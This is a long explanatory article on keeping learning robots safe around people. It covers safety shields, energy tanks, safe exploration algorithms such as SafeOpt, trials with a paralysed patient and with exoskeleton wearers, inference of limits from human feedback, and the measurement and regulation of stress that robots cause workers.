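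The shielded robot still failed to reach about 35% of its random targets. In about 25% of episodes it ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way. Another 10% ended when the simulated person walked into the robot after it had stopped. Thumm and Althoff count these as safe collisions because the robot wasn't moving. A real person could bruise a hip on a stationary metal arm, and controlling the robot's speed wouldn't prevent that. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues use the similar case of a person suddenly running into a motionless robot to argue that safety can't depend on the robot's behaviour alone.

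The proof also assumes that the sensors locate every part of the body to within a known error, that no part moves faster than 2 metres per second, and that the motors follow the planned path exactly. If a camera misses a hand behind a panel, the shield detects nobody there and allows the movement. If the shield's calculations omit a delay of 50 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second will be 10 centimetres from its calculated position.

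### Contact without clamping

A robot that always stops before contact can't take a screw out of someone's palm. It could instead touch people and stop as soon as it senses the contact, for instance from a change in motor current. Thumm and colleagues (2024) reject this as the main protection because the robot reacts too late to reduce the first peak of force much. The robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches the person.

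Their newer shield permits contact on that basis. Where the worst-case regions overlap, it compares the energy of the moving part with a limit for the body part it could touch. It also uses these regions to check whether the robot could clamp the person, and it applies the higher limit for free contact only when it can rule that out. Thumm and colleagues cite tests with sharp edges in which serious skin injuries began at impact speeds 5 to 20 times as high when the body part was free to move as when it was clamped.

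The shield limits the impact but not any lasting pressure that follows. If a finger is caught under the gripper, a robot that stops will keep it trapped, so a separate controller has to sense the pressure and release the finger. The system also needs to know where the person is, to within a known error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used motion tracking for this in their experiments. They built this shield on the 2022 one, so it can take commands from a learning robot.

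### A budget of energy

An energy tank needs no information about the person at all. The "tank" is a number in the controller, and it starts at a chosen amount of energy, $e_0$. At each step the controller subtracts the energy that the motors have put into the arm:

$$e_{k+1}=e_k-\max\{0,\ w_k^{\mathsf T}(q_{k+1}-q_k)\}$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of motor torques during step $k$, and $q_k$ is the list of joint angles at the start of that step. For example, a motor that turns a joint by 0.1 radians with a torque of 5 newton-metres uses 0.5 joules. Because the formula takes the maximum with zero, braking doesn't refill the tank. When the tank is empty, the controller either sets the torques to zero or brakes the joints and ends the episode.

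Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, kept such a tank active while a simulated motor, with no people involved, learned to swing a rod upright and balance it. They trained one learner without a tank, then measured the most energy it needed for the task over 100 episodes. They gave a second learner a tank holding that much energy from the start. Both reached the same final score, but the unlimited learner used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The limited learner took longer to learn, because episodes ended early whenever the tank was empty, but it finished with a more energy-efficient way to do the task.

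When an empty tank ends the episode, a learner that loses points at every step can improve its score by emptying the tank quickly. The rewards therefore have to be zero or positive.

The tank's size came from running a learner with no energy limit, which is acceptable only in a simulator, and it was based on what the task needed, not on what a person can tolerate. With ISO's values, a clamped hand can absorb about 0.13 joules before the force reaches 140 newtons. A tank holding that much would let the 10-kilogram robot from the worked case reach its clamping limit of 0.16 metres per second once before it was empty. A fuller tank would let the robot work, but all of that energy could be in the arm's motion when it hits someone. The tank also counts only the energy the motors supply, so it misses the energy of an arm that drops under its own weight.

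Control engineers value energy tanks because they make a robot passive, meaning that it can't feed unlimited energy into whatever it touches. The 2026 review warns against treating passivity as safety, because a robot with a large but finite store of energy is still passive and can release dangerous amounts very quickly. Some newer designs therefore also limit power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank.

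### Learning in simulation first

Attempts with a real robot use up time, equipment and the effort of people who supervise and reset it, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. A failure may also break something or leave the robot unable to continue. A mistake in a simulator uses only computing time, but difficulties arise when the trained robot moves from the simulator to the real world.

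Mulkana and colleagues moved their trained policy to a real UR3e arm with the energy filter switched on. The twelve volunteers in the test met the robot only after it had finished learning. Each held out five objects in two positions, three times per position, for a total of 360 handovers. Contact forces stayed below 10 newtons in every handover and below 7 newtons in 95% of them.

The arm was less accurate than it had been in the simulator. Only half of 30 separate reaching movements ended within a centimetre of the target, and the average height error was 4.2 centimetres. This could matter for safety because the policy takes smaller steps as it approaches the hand, so an arm that is several centimetres off may reach the hand before it has slowed down. Mulkana and colleagues blame differences in joint friction, motor delay and the simulation of contact, as well as the filter, which suppressed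 small corrections near the target. The volunteers had been told to be careful, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper. The researchers say this didn't affect the force readings, but a distracted worker would be a harder test.

A robot can also learn in simulation what is dangerous, then learn the task itself in the real world. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot watched one video of a person doing a household job, such as putting a bottle in the fridge. It then tried variations of the person's movements until it found some that worked with its own body. Before each attempt, neural networks estimated the risk of failure. Each network had learned in simulation to recognise one kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object. If every option looked unsafe, the robot reversed its last movement and tried something else.

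Over seven tasks, 14.2% of the robot's actions were unsafe when it explored without these networks and 0.6% when it used them. The robot learned on real hardware, but among furniture and household objects. People demonstrated the tasks, and someone watched the robot and flagged unsafe actions, but it wasn't learning to touch anyone. One unsafe action in about 170 may be tolerable when the robot bumps into a cupboard, but it would be far too many next to a worker's head. The networks recognise only dangers similar to those in the simulator, and reversing a movement can't undo some damage, such as a broken glass. The networks also gave false alarms that blocked useful actions, so when the robot simply copied the person's movements, it completed some stages more often without them.

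### When the bounds are too tight

A filter that blocks too much leaves the robot little to learn from. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an existing filter restricted movement unnecessarily. Near the boundary of the safe region, it weakened movement both towards the boundary and away from it, so a robot that had drifted to the edge had trouble getting back. They changed the filter to weaken only movement towards the boundary.

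The two versions were compared in simulation, without people, using 15 training runs for each method. The tasks were air hockey with a robot arm, air hockey with a simpler three-joint arm, and a drone following a moving target around a pillar. With the new filter, the robots learned faster in all three tasks and had better final performance overall. Violations were generally similar or fewer, except at the start of training, when the robot had more freedom to move. In the full air-hockey task, faster strokes could still cause small violations because the filter's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller. A real arm would probably introduce further errors.

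Magliano and colleagues also trained a learner without the filter. On the drone and one version of the simpler arm, it still broke the limits at the end of training, and scored higher by doing so. More training doesn't fix this, because the highest-scoring behaviour in those tasks is unsafe. On the full robot arm, the unfiltered learner couldn't learn the task at all.

Bounds can also be tight because the robot has too little information. According to the 2026 review's figures, a robot that must allow for clamping a person's face can move at only about 5% of the average speed it could use near a hand that is free to move. Better sensing would let a learning robot recover much of that speed, but the person's safety would then depend on the sensors being right.

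## Can a learner find an unknown limit without crossing it?

Every filter and shield for a learning robot starts from a limit that people supplied, such as 140 newtons for a clamped hand, but sometimes nobody knows the limit. A stroke patient may find a grip painful that a factory worker would hardly notice, and ISO's table isn't meant for patients. Researchers in Mainz and Magdeburg found volunteers' thresholds by crossing them with the volunteers' consent. Some algorithms can instead approach a person's limit from below and stop short of it if certain assumptions about the person are true, though people still have to choose how much discomfort is too much.

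### How SafeOpt works

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a well-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt. Suppose a rehabilitation robot presses on a patient's forearm, and firmer pressure does more good. After each press the patient rates the discomfort from 0 to 10, and the patient and therapist have agreed that it must not exceed 3. SafeOpt would then work like this:

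1. It begins with a safe seed, here a press of 20 newtons that the therapist knows to be acceptable.
2. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the ratings so far. For every force, tried or untried, the model gives an estimate of the discomfort and a range of uncertainty around it. The range is narrow near forces that the robot has tried and wide far from them.
3. It certifies a new force only if the worst plausible discomfort there is within the limit.
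4. It looks among the certified forces for those that might be the best, and for those whose rating could allow it to certify more. From these it picks the one with the widest range of uncertainty.
5. The robot presses with that force, the patient gives a rating, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

Sui and colleagues write the rule in step 3 for a reward that must stay above a threshold. For discomfort, which must stay below one, the signs are reversed, and SafeOpt certifies a new force $x'$ if

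$$u_t(x)+L\,\lvert x'-x\rvert\le h$$

for at least one force $x$ that it has already certified.

- $u_t(x)$ is the upper end of the uncertainty range for discomfort at $x$ in round $t$.
- $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that discomfort can rise for each extra newton.
- $h$ is the limit.

Suppose the discomfort at 20 newtons is 1 ± 0.5, and the designer assumes that it rises by at most 0.05 per newton. At worst, the discomfort is 1.5, which is 1.5 below the limit of 3. Rising that much would take at least another 30 newtons, so SafeOpt certifies every force up to 50 newtons after trying only one.

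If discomfort really rises by 0.1 per newton, it passes 3 at 40 newtons and reaches 4 at 50. SafeOpt might well choose 50 newtons next, because the most uncertain forces are usually those farthest from anything the robot has tried. The rating of 4 would show that the assumption was wrong, but only after the robot had hurt the patient.

| Assumed greatest rise per newton | SafeOpt certifies up to | True discomfort there, if the rise is really 0.1 |
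|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 N | 4.0 |
| 0.10 | 35 N | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 27.5 N | 1.75 |

Suppose the assumption of 0.05 is correct and the patient rates 50 newtons at 2 ± 0.5. The worst case is 2.5, so SafeOpt can certify another 10 newtons, up to 60. If repeated presses at 50 newtons narrow the range to ± 0.2, it can certify up to 66. The steps shrink as the limit gets closer, unlike the equal steps of Fraunhofer's pendulum, because a worst case of 2.9 leaves room for only 2 more newtons.

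The repeated presses help only if they all measure the same thing. An arm can become sore after several presses.

Sui and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every action that SafeOpt tries is safe, where $\delta$ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. The same theorem guarantees that after a finite number of trials SafeOpt finds an action close to the best one it could reach safely, which may not be the best action overall. For example, if a comfortable way of walking lies beyond a band of painful ones, SafeOpt can't cross the band to find it.

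The method also depends on warning signs. A learner that observes discomfort of 1 and then 2 can tell that 3 is near. If a harm gives no sign until it happens, the learner has no such readings and must rely entirely on the assumed value of $L$.

### Choosing the smoothness constant

Designers rarely know $L$. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) says that the cautious choice, the worst-case constant, is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from growing. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) shows that an underestimate can hurt efficiency as well as safety. In its test with a simple curve, a constant that was too small led the algorithm to waste trials where they were unlikely to extend the safe set.

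*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants leave out $L$. They certify a force when the model's uncertainty range for discomfort at that force lies within the limit. These variants still assume smoothness, because the Gaussian process has a kernel, a formula chosen by the designer that determines how closely discomfort at 20 newtons is related to discomfort at 30. If the kernel makes the curve too smooth, the uncertainty ranges are too narrow and the algorithm certifies forces that it shouldn't.

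Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on artificial functions drawn from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes. SafeOpt very rarely tried anything unsafe, as one would expect, since the functions were built to satisfy its assumptions.

Another test of SafeOpt used recorded film ratings from 943 people, with a disliked film as the harm and the average of all ratings as the limit. For one user, the search started from *Return of the Jedi*, which that user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the limit. An algorithm without a safety rule suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer* as its fourth film, which the user had rated below the limit. SafeOpt did occasionally make unsafe recommendations. The mathematics works for harms without physical contact as long as someone can quantify them, although a bad film is a very mild harm.

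A third test used data on 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats. SafeOpt chose among settings that researchers had already tried, so it could not hurt any animal.

### Stimulating a patient's spinal cord

The first live trial on a person came three years later. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, worked with a patient whose arms and legs were paralysed. Stimulating the spinal cord can help such a patient grip, but a bad stimulation pattern is often painful and can set back rehabilitation. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first extends the set of safe patterns as far as it can, then looks for the most effective one in that set, whereas SafeOpt mixes the two tasks. A designer can therefore measure comfort and benefit on different scales, and ask the patient only about comfort during the first stage.

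The patient went through 564 trials over ten weeks. In each one, StageOpt chose a pattern for an implant with 32 electrode channels, and it never chose an unsafe one. The physicians were confident that it had found all the reachable safe patterns after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 it was finding patterns that worked better than the physicians' best choice.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient. If the trials were independent, 564 trials without a violation would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about one in 190. The algorithm chose only which electrodes to use, while the researchers tested the strength and frequency of the current exhaustively over a narrow range fixed beforehand. Strength is the setting most like the force of a robot's push, and it was kept within an ordinary known limit.

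Sui and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate $L$ may be hard to obtain in practice. They also assume that the patient's condition and response don't change over time, which is odd for ten weeks of rehabilitation, since a pattern that was safe in the first week might not be safe in the tenth.

*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, a simulation study, notes that slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients. A small change in the setting can thus cause a large change in harm, which is when a smoothness assumption is most dangerous. In the study's simulations, standard methods did poorly when the treatment's effect was small, as it is in most neurological and psychiatric uses. They spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, where uncertainty was highest.

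A later method trades some safety for speed. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for tuning hundreds or thousands of settings at once, for example to control the muscles of a simulated arm. On a test problem with 1,000 settings, SafeOpt couldn't get beyond its starting points. The new algorithm requires only that each trial be safe with a probability that the designer chooses. If that probability is 95%, 500 trials could include 25 violations on average. The team also used the method to tune nerve stimulation that makes a person move. Whether 25 violations would be acceptable there depends on how serious each one is, for example whether it causes a twinge or a seizure.

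### Exoskeletons and the gaits that wearers dislike

Some researchers working with exoskeletons, powered frames that move or assist the wearer's legs, also accept a few bad trials. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, argue that safe exploration treats every unsafe action as a catastrophe, which makes it too cautious when an occasional unpleasant step does no lasting harm. They wanted to map which gaits a wearer likes, and their algorithm is designed to avoid a "region of avoidance", the gaits that feel so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat them.

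Three people without disabilities walked in an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints. The algorithm varied step length, step duration and pelvis tilt in two directions, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. Each person tried 40 and rated each one very bad, bad, neutral or good. They could also say whether a gait was better than the one before. In the last ten trials, the researchers checked the algorithm's predictions, leaving out gaits it predicted would be very bad. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating.

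ROIAL has no safe seed, so its first gait is random. It estimates how much the wearer will like a gait, $\hat f$, and how uncertain that estimate is, $\hat\sigma$, and allows the gait if

$$\hat f+\lambda\hat\sigma>b,$$

where $b$ is the boundary of the region of avoidance. With a positive $\lambda$, a gait that the algorithm knows little about gets the benefit of the doubt, whereas SafeOpt would rule it out. The researchers used 0.45 in the trials with people. In simulation, lower values led to fewer bad gaits. At −0.45 the algorithm still predicted preferences among the acceptable gaits about as well as when it could try everything. More caution might therefore have cost them little.

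All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic tilt in either direction, but they disagreed about step length and duration. For those two settings, one wearer's map would poorly predict the next wearer's preferences, so each new wearer has to test some gaits.

Newer work has reduced the number of trials. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds. In each round, the wearer compared two settings of these parameters and chose one. With the resulting settings, wearers used about 15% less energy than when walking without assistance. Fewer rounds mean less fatigue and fewer chances of a bad setting. But the choice shows only which setting the wearer preferred, and both may have hurt. The hardware gives some protection because the motors can't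 exceed a torque of 22 newton-metres, whatever the algorithm's output.

### When the learner doesn't know how the world responds

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, so a press at 50 newtons doesn't change what happens at the next press. But each action a moving robot takes puts it in a new position, and an action that is harmless now may lead to a collision two seconds later. The learner therefore has to predict, before it has much data, how its surroundings will respond.

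Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy that is known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or from old recordings, and let the robot depart from it only while it can still afford to go back. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The sum is the cost the robot has already incurred in this episode. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The other symbols are those of the constrained decision problem, with $d$ as the safety budget. If the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6, a $Q$ of 3 brings the total to 9, and the robot may take the proposed action. A $Q$ of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

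The estimate is pessimistic because the algorithm adds a penalty for uncertainty wherever its model has little data. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the robot can leave the cautious policy more often. The main policy trains inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without causing harm. Each simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, so the main policy does better by finding routes that avoid a takeover.

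Vignola and colleagues deal with uncertainty differently. Their algorithm draws many complete versions of how the world might work, all compatible with what it knows, and accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly tightened budget in every one of them. The argument for safety is that at least one version is probably close to the truth. If a single random version has a probability $p$ of being close enough, then $M$ versions contain at least one close one with probability $1-\delta$ when

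$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

That takes 299 versions for $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, and about three million for $p$ of one in a million and the same $\delta$. Vignola and colleagues concede that the number can be large and report that far fewer versions were enough in practice, but the proof does not apply when fewer are used.

Both methods have proofs that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proofs assume random disturbances of a simple form and a known bound on how complicated the true dynamics can be. Wendl and colleagues also assume known Lipschitz constants. Each method also needs at least one policy that is safe under every version of the world that seems possible at the start.

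The teams tested their algorithms on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres. The car received a new command 60 times a second. In five training runs, SOOPER stayed within the constraint throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. Vignola and colleagues did three runs, starting from recordings of real drives, and their car also stayed within its constraint while improving. A version that checked only the average prediction, instead of each one, did worse on the safety measure during training.

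In the car experiments, both teams measured uncertainty by how much a group of neural networks disagreed. The proofs apply there only if the networks disagree wherever they could be wrong. Vignola and colleagues limited the expected energy that the car lost in collisions with the obstacle, and a limit of that kind can allow an occasional bump. Protecting a worker's hand requires limits that hold at every moment, which both teams leave to future work. Both methods also rely on a return to the initial state before each episode, which is possible with a car but not with a bruised patient.

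### Learning the limit by watching or asking people

A learner can also learn about a limit from people who already know roughly where it is. The safest source is a demonstration. Suppose a worker carrying a running drill always takes a five-second route around a colleague, although the direct route takes three. If the worker is otherwise trying to be quick, something must make the direct route unacceptable. Inverse constrained learning automates this reasoning. It compares what skilled people do with what would earn the most reward, and looks for constraints that explain the difference.

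The robot can learn this without going near the colleague. But the demonstrations all lie on the safe side, so they show only that the limit is somewhere between the route taken and the route avoided. The worker may have kept a metre away when half a metre would do, or may have walked that way out of habit. A cautious learner would keep the full metre, as would one that assumes the worker left no unnecessary margin. A learner that looks for the mildest constraint that fits the demonstrations might accept a much smaller distance.

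Physical corrections give more specific information. In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that a robot arm should treat a person's push as evidence of what the person wants, rather than as a disturbance to resist. If someone pushes the arm down towards the table while it carries a cup, the robot gives more weight to staying low and replans the rest of the movement. The push adjusts a trade-off but doesn't create a limit, and it comes after the robot has begun to do something unwanted. If nobody pushes, the movement may be fine, or the person may have missed a problem or been unable to reach the arm.

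People can also compare recordings of the robot's behaviour and mark each as safe or unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, favour this because demonstrations from experts are expensive and sometimes impossible to get. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of two recordings, the probability that a person prefers the first is

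$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_1-C_2}}.$$

The algorithm adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the answers. Li, Ruan and Geng found that this approach can dangerously underestimate the average cost. Comparisons show which of two runs is worse but not by how much, and in robotics the worst runs can be far worse than the rest, because one collision often leads to another. Suppose nine runs each have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 150. The average is 24, which breaks a limit of 20. A model that puts the bad run at 30 still ranks all ten correctly and classes the bad one as unsafe, but its average is 12, so the learner wrongly calculates that it is well within the limit.

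Their remedy is a "dead zone". When a person marks a run as unsafe, training pushes its cost beyond the limit by a set margin, which stretches the upper end of the scale. In simulated navigation tasks this brought the true average cost of the trained robots below the limit:

| Task | Limit | Cost known exactly | Standard preference model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
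| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The margin needs tuning, because the robots became too cautious when Li, Ruan and Geng doubled it from its best value. The method also assumes that people never make mistakes or contradict themselves, which is unrealistic when they are judging discomfort. In a small test on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the new method's answers for harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons, against 76.5% for an earlier method based on the standard model.

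These figures describe robots after training. The method doesn't keep them within the limit while they learn, and it needs examples of unsafe behaviour for people to label. A simulator can produce these examples without hurting anyone, but collecting them with real patients would mean hurting someone, unless people can judge behaviour that hasn't happened.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

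Sui and colleagues call safe learning without any assumptions ["a hopeless task"]. Suppose two patients have given the same ratings for every force up to 20 newtons, but at 25 newtons the first would feel a little more pressure and the second would feel sharp pain. Until the robot tries 25 newtons, it has the same data about both, so any rule that leads it to try that force on the first patient also leads it to do so on the second. The robot can avoid hurting the second patient only if it never tries anything new or has some reason to rule such a patient out.

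More data from the safe range doesn't help, and neither do better algorithms, because both patients would supply the same data. Even the first press needs justification, which is why SafeOpt has a seed and the race cars had a policy or recordings to start from. Vignola and colleagues make the same point about unknown dynamics, where nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the world may behave.

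The only choice left is what to assume. SafeOpt rules out the second patient by assuming that discomfort can't jump between 20 and 25 newtons. The learner can't check this assumption safely, because it would have to press at 25 newtons to do so.

Even when every assumption is true, the guarantees allow failure with probability $\delta$. If a firm sets $\delta$ at 5% for each wearer and sells 1,000 exoskeletons, up to 50 wearers on average could experience at least one unsafe setting. A smaller $\delta$ reduces that number but widens the uncertainty ranges, so each wearer needs more trials.

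Measurements on other people are one source of prior knowledge. Suppose researchers measure how steeply discomfort rises in 100 volunteers and use the steepest value as $L$. If a new patient comes from the same population, the chance that their discomfort rises more steeply than $L$ is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Those data don't give the chance for someone unlike the volunteers, such as a patient with nerve damage when all the volunteers were healthy.

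## Can fear and stress around robots be given limits too?

A robot arm that swings towards a worker's face and stops just short of it stays within every contact limit. It may still frighten the worker, and an arm that does this all day may wear the worker down. Roboticists were measuring these effects before ISO had its table of contact limits, and some hoped to produce limits for stress as well.

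### Two metres, and half a metre per second

The early work came from Japanese factory research. In *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators Induced by the Assembly Support*, Kato and Arai (2009) used physiological signals to study stress in people assembling products with a robot's help. Stress rose when the robot approached faster or came closer. They expected their results to help in writing safety standards.

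A year later, Arai and colleagues proposed that a robot should stay more than 2 metres from the operator and approach at less than 0.5 metres per second, and that the operator should get notice before it moves. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021), a survey of 114 papers, reports these values but not how many people Arai's team tested. Several later experiments on people working beside robot arms had between 24 and 42 volunteers, compared with 100 in the Mainz pain trials and 112 in Magdeburg.

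Arai's distance of 2 metres is almost three times what a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs to stop before any contact. In the worked example of ISO's separation formula, a robot moving at 1 metre per second had to keep 1.09 metres from someone walking towards it. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking, that falls to about 0.69 metres. Two metres might suit a robot that works in the same room as a person, but it is too far for a robot that has to hand someone a screw.

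The proposed speed is more practical. It is about three times the 0.16 metres per second allowed near a clamped hand in the worked case, but well below the 1.36 metres per second allowed for a hand that is free to move. A robot can therefore alarm someone even when it is moving slowly enough not to hurt a free hand.

If a robot can't stay 2 metres from a person, its designer would want to know whether 1 metre at half the speed would keep the person just as calm. Separate values for distance and speed don't show this. The survey discusses why guidelines based on a single parameter are hard to set.

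### Sweat, heartbeats and questionnaires

The survey describes four ways to assess how safe people feel: questionnaires, physiological measurements, observation of behaviour, and devices that people use to report discomfort directly.

Skin conductance is a common physiological measure. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and this happens within seconds, so an experimenter can match the change to a particular movement of the robot. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, is harder to tie to a single event. Neither signal is specific to fear, since lifting a heavy part also changes the heartbeat and a pleasant surprise can make someone's palms sweat.

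Researchers can ask people about fear directly in a questionnaire. The fourth experiment in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) used a version of the scale with twelve questions about the time spent with a robot. Some are about how nervous or stressed the person felt, others about how likely the robot was to cause pain or how menacing it was. The last three are about how alert, vigilant and cautious the person was. Those three make sense in a measure of perceived danger, but they would be a problem in a limit on harm, because a worker who is alert and cautious near a fast robot may be behaving sensibly.

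The survey found conflicting responses, and roboticists have no agreed rule for which measure counts when, for example, someone's skin reacts strongly but the person reports feeling calm. The setting can also make results harder to interpret. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) notes that earlier physiological studies gave people a task known to be stressful, such as a presentation or a quiz, and looked at what changed when a robot took a human's place. None of those studies had mobile robots moving freely around people. The Austin team behind the 2024 paper therefore combined several methods in a study with four robot behaviours and two seating positions. They describe perceived safety around mobile robots as still understudied in many domains.

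### How fear differs from pain

The pain trials had a clear stopping point, the first slight pain. Volunteers can also use devices to report discomfort while a robot is moving. In principle, researchers could speed a robot up until each person reported unease, then calculate percentiles as they did for pain. They would first have to agree on which reaction to stop at, since being alert, uneasy, startled and frightened are different states.

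They would also need to know what harm that point protects people from. Pain can signal a bruise or a fracture. For stress, the harm might be exhaustion or illness after months beside a machine. Such harm depends on repeated exposure and on the rest of the job, so it wouldn't appear in a session of an hour or two.

People also get used to robots. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments that counted how often a robot's movement made someone flinch. Participants quickly got used to the motions. Gender, age, profession and anxiety about technology had no significant effect, whereas sex made a clear difference to pain at many parts of the body. Another study, which used vital signs such as heart rate, also found that people felt safer as the experiment went on, and that earlier experience with robots made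 no difference.

Because people habituate to robots, the same person can have a different threshold in the afternoon than in the morning. A limit based on reactions to first encounters would soon be stricter than necessary. One based on reactions at the end of a session would be too loose for a new worker, and perhaps for an experienced one when the robot does something unfamiliar.

Fear also depends on what people expect. In the *Perceived Danger* experiment, each participant met a walking robot twice, and in one of the two conditions it walked at 2 metres per second. The researchers had assured everyone beforehand that the robot posed no danger, and they kept its path clear of the participants, so they expected low scores and only small differences between the conditions. The volunteers in Mainz felt pain even though they knew exactly what the plunger would do, but telling people that a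 robot is safe removes some of the fear the experiment is meant to measure. Researchers are ethically required to give that reassurance, so the data come from the mild end of the scale.

This also makes warnings more useful than they are against pain. Notice of a movement can take away the surprise, whereas a warning doesn't weaken a blow of 280 newtons, though it may help someone dodge it. But more information isn't always calming. Stress went up when Kato and Arai added voice guidance and a light pointer to written assembly instructions. Those instructions were about the work, not the robot, but an arm that announced every movement might have the same effect.

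### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. Its rules on moving parts address dangerous contact in the same sentence as "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery". Manufacturers must adapt their prevention of both to situations where people and machines share a space without working together, and to situations where they interact.

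A separate section on ergonomics covers the operator, which includes anyone who installs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine. Under the intended conditions of use, the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress must be eliminated or "reduced to the minimum possible". Manufacturers must take into account principles such as leaving enough room to move and avoiding a pace of work set by the machine. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must also tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. This requirement is a counterpart in European law to the one of Arai's three recommendations that has no number.

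Little of this duty is new. The European Commission (2015) had already listed psychological stress in its guidance on the ergonomics section of the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces.

The Regulation doesn't contain a force limit either. European law on machinery states general requirements and leaves most of the numbers to technical standards. The difference between contact and stress appears when a manufacturer looks for those standards:

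| | Contact with the back of the hand | Psychological stress |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in the Regulation | Prevent contact that could lead to accidents | Adapt prevention to the situation; reduce the operator's stress to the minimum possible |
| Number in a standard | 140 N for clamping, 280 N for a blow | None |
| Test on an installed robot | Force sensor and pressure film | No agreed test |

Unlike a force limit, a requirement to reduce stress to "the minimum possible" doesn't set an acceptable level. A robot that clamps a hand with 139 newtons is within ISO's force limit, and the manufacturer doesn't have to show that 120 was impossible. With stress, a slower robot would nearly always be a little less stressful, so the manufacturer has to argue that further reduction isn't possible, and an inspector has to decide whether to accept that argument.

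For noise, the Regulation also requires the lowest level that technical progress allows, but it lets a manufacturer compare the machine with similar ones. Such a comparison might work for stress even without a known threshold, if everyone used the same test.

The lack of a numerical limit for stress is especially awkward when a robot learns. The Regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during its learning phase, that could lead to a hazardous situation. An installer can password-protect a force setting of 140 newtons, but there is no equivalent setting for stress.

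A recent amendment to the Machinery Regulation does not change the stress clauses. It is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that simplifies EU rules, and it came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation still applies from January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. The amending text from the Council of the European Union requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the annex that contains the stress clauses. These requirements are meant to reflect the EU's AI Act and must apply by 2 August 2028.

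### Standards without a number

The request to standards bodies under the Regulation does at least cover the ergonomics of psychological stress and mental workload, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered*. The notice, which gives the view of Europe's trade union confederation, mentions no limit values.

Existing documents treat stress as something to consider. An ISO technical report (2016) on ergonomics in machine safety lists it among the possible consequences of poor design, along with discomfort, fatigue and human error. A revision of EN 614-1, the European standard on ergonomic design principles for machinery, began in July 2025, according to DIN's project page. The planned text offers principles that designers will have to interpret for the use they have in mind. No standard seems to include a numerical value for fear or stress around robots.

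The British guide BS 8611 covers the broadest range of harms. Its 2016 edition introduced the idea of ethical harm, meaning anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. This includes anxiety about a moving arm, as well as embarrassment, deception and addiction, which can occur even if the robot doesn't move. A designer identifies a robot's ethical hazards, judges how likely and serious each one is, and looks for ways to reduce the risk, much as in an ordinary risk assessment. The guide helps designers notice harms that ISO's contact table leaves out. But it sets no level at which anxiety becomes unacceptable, so two careful designers could disagree about the same robot and have no measurement to settle it.

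### Limiting how often people flinch

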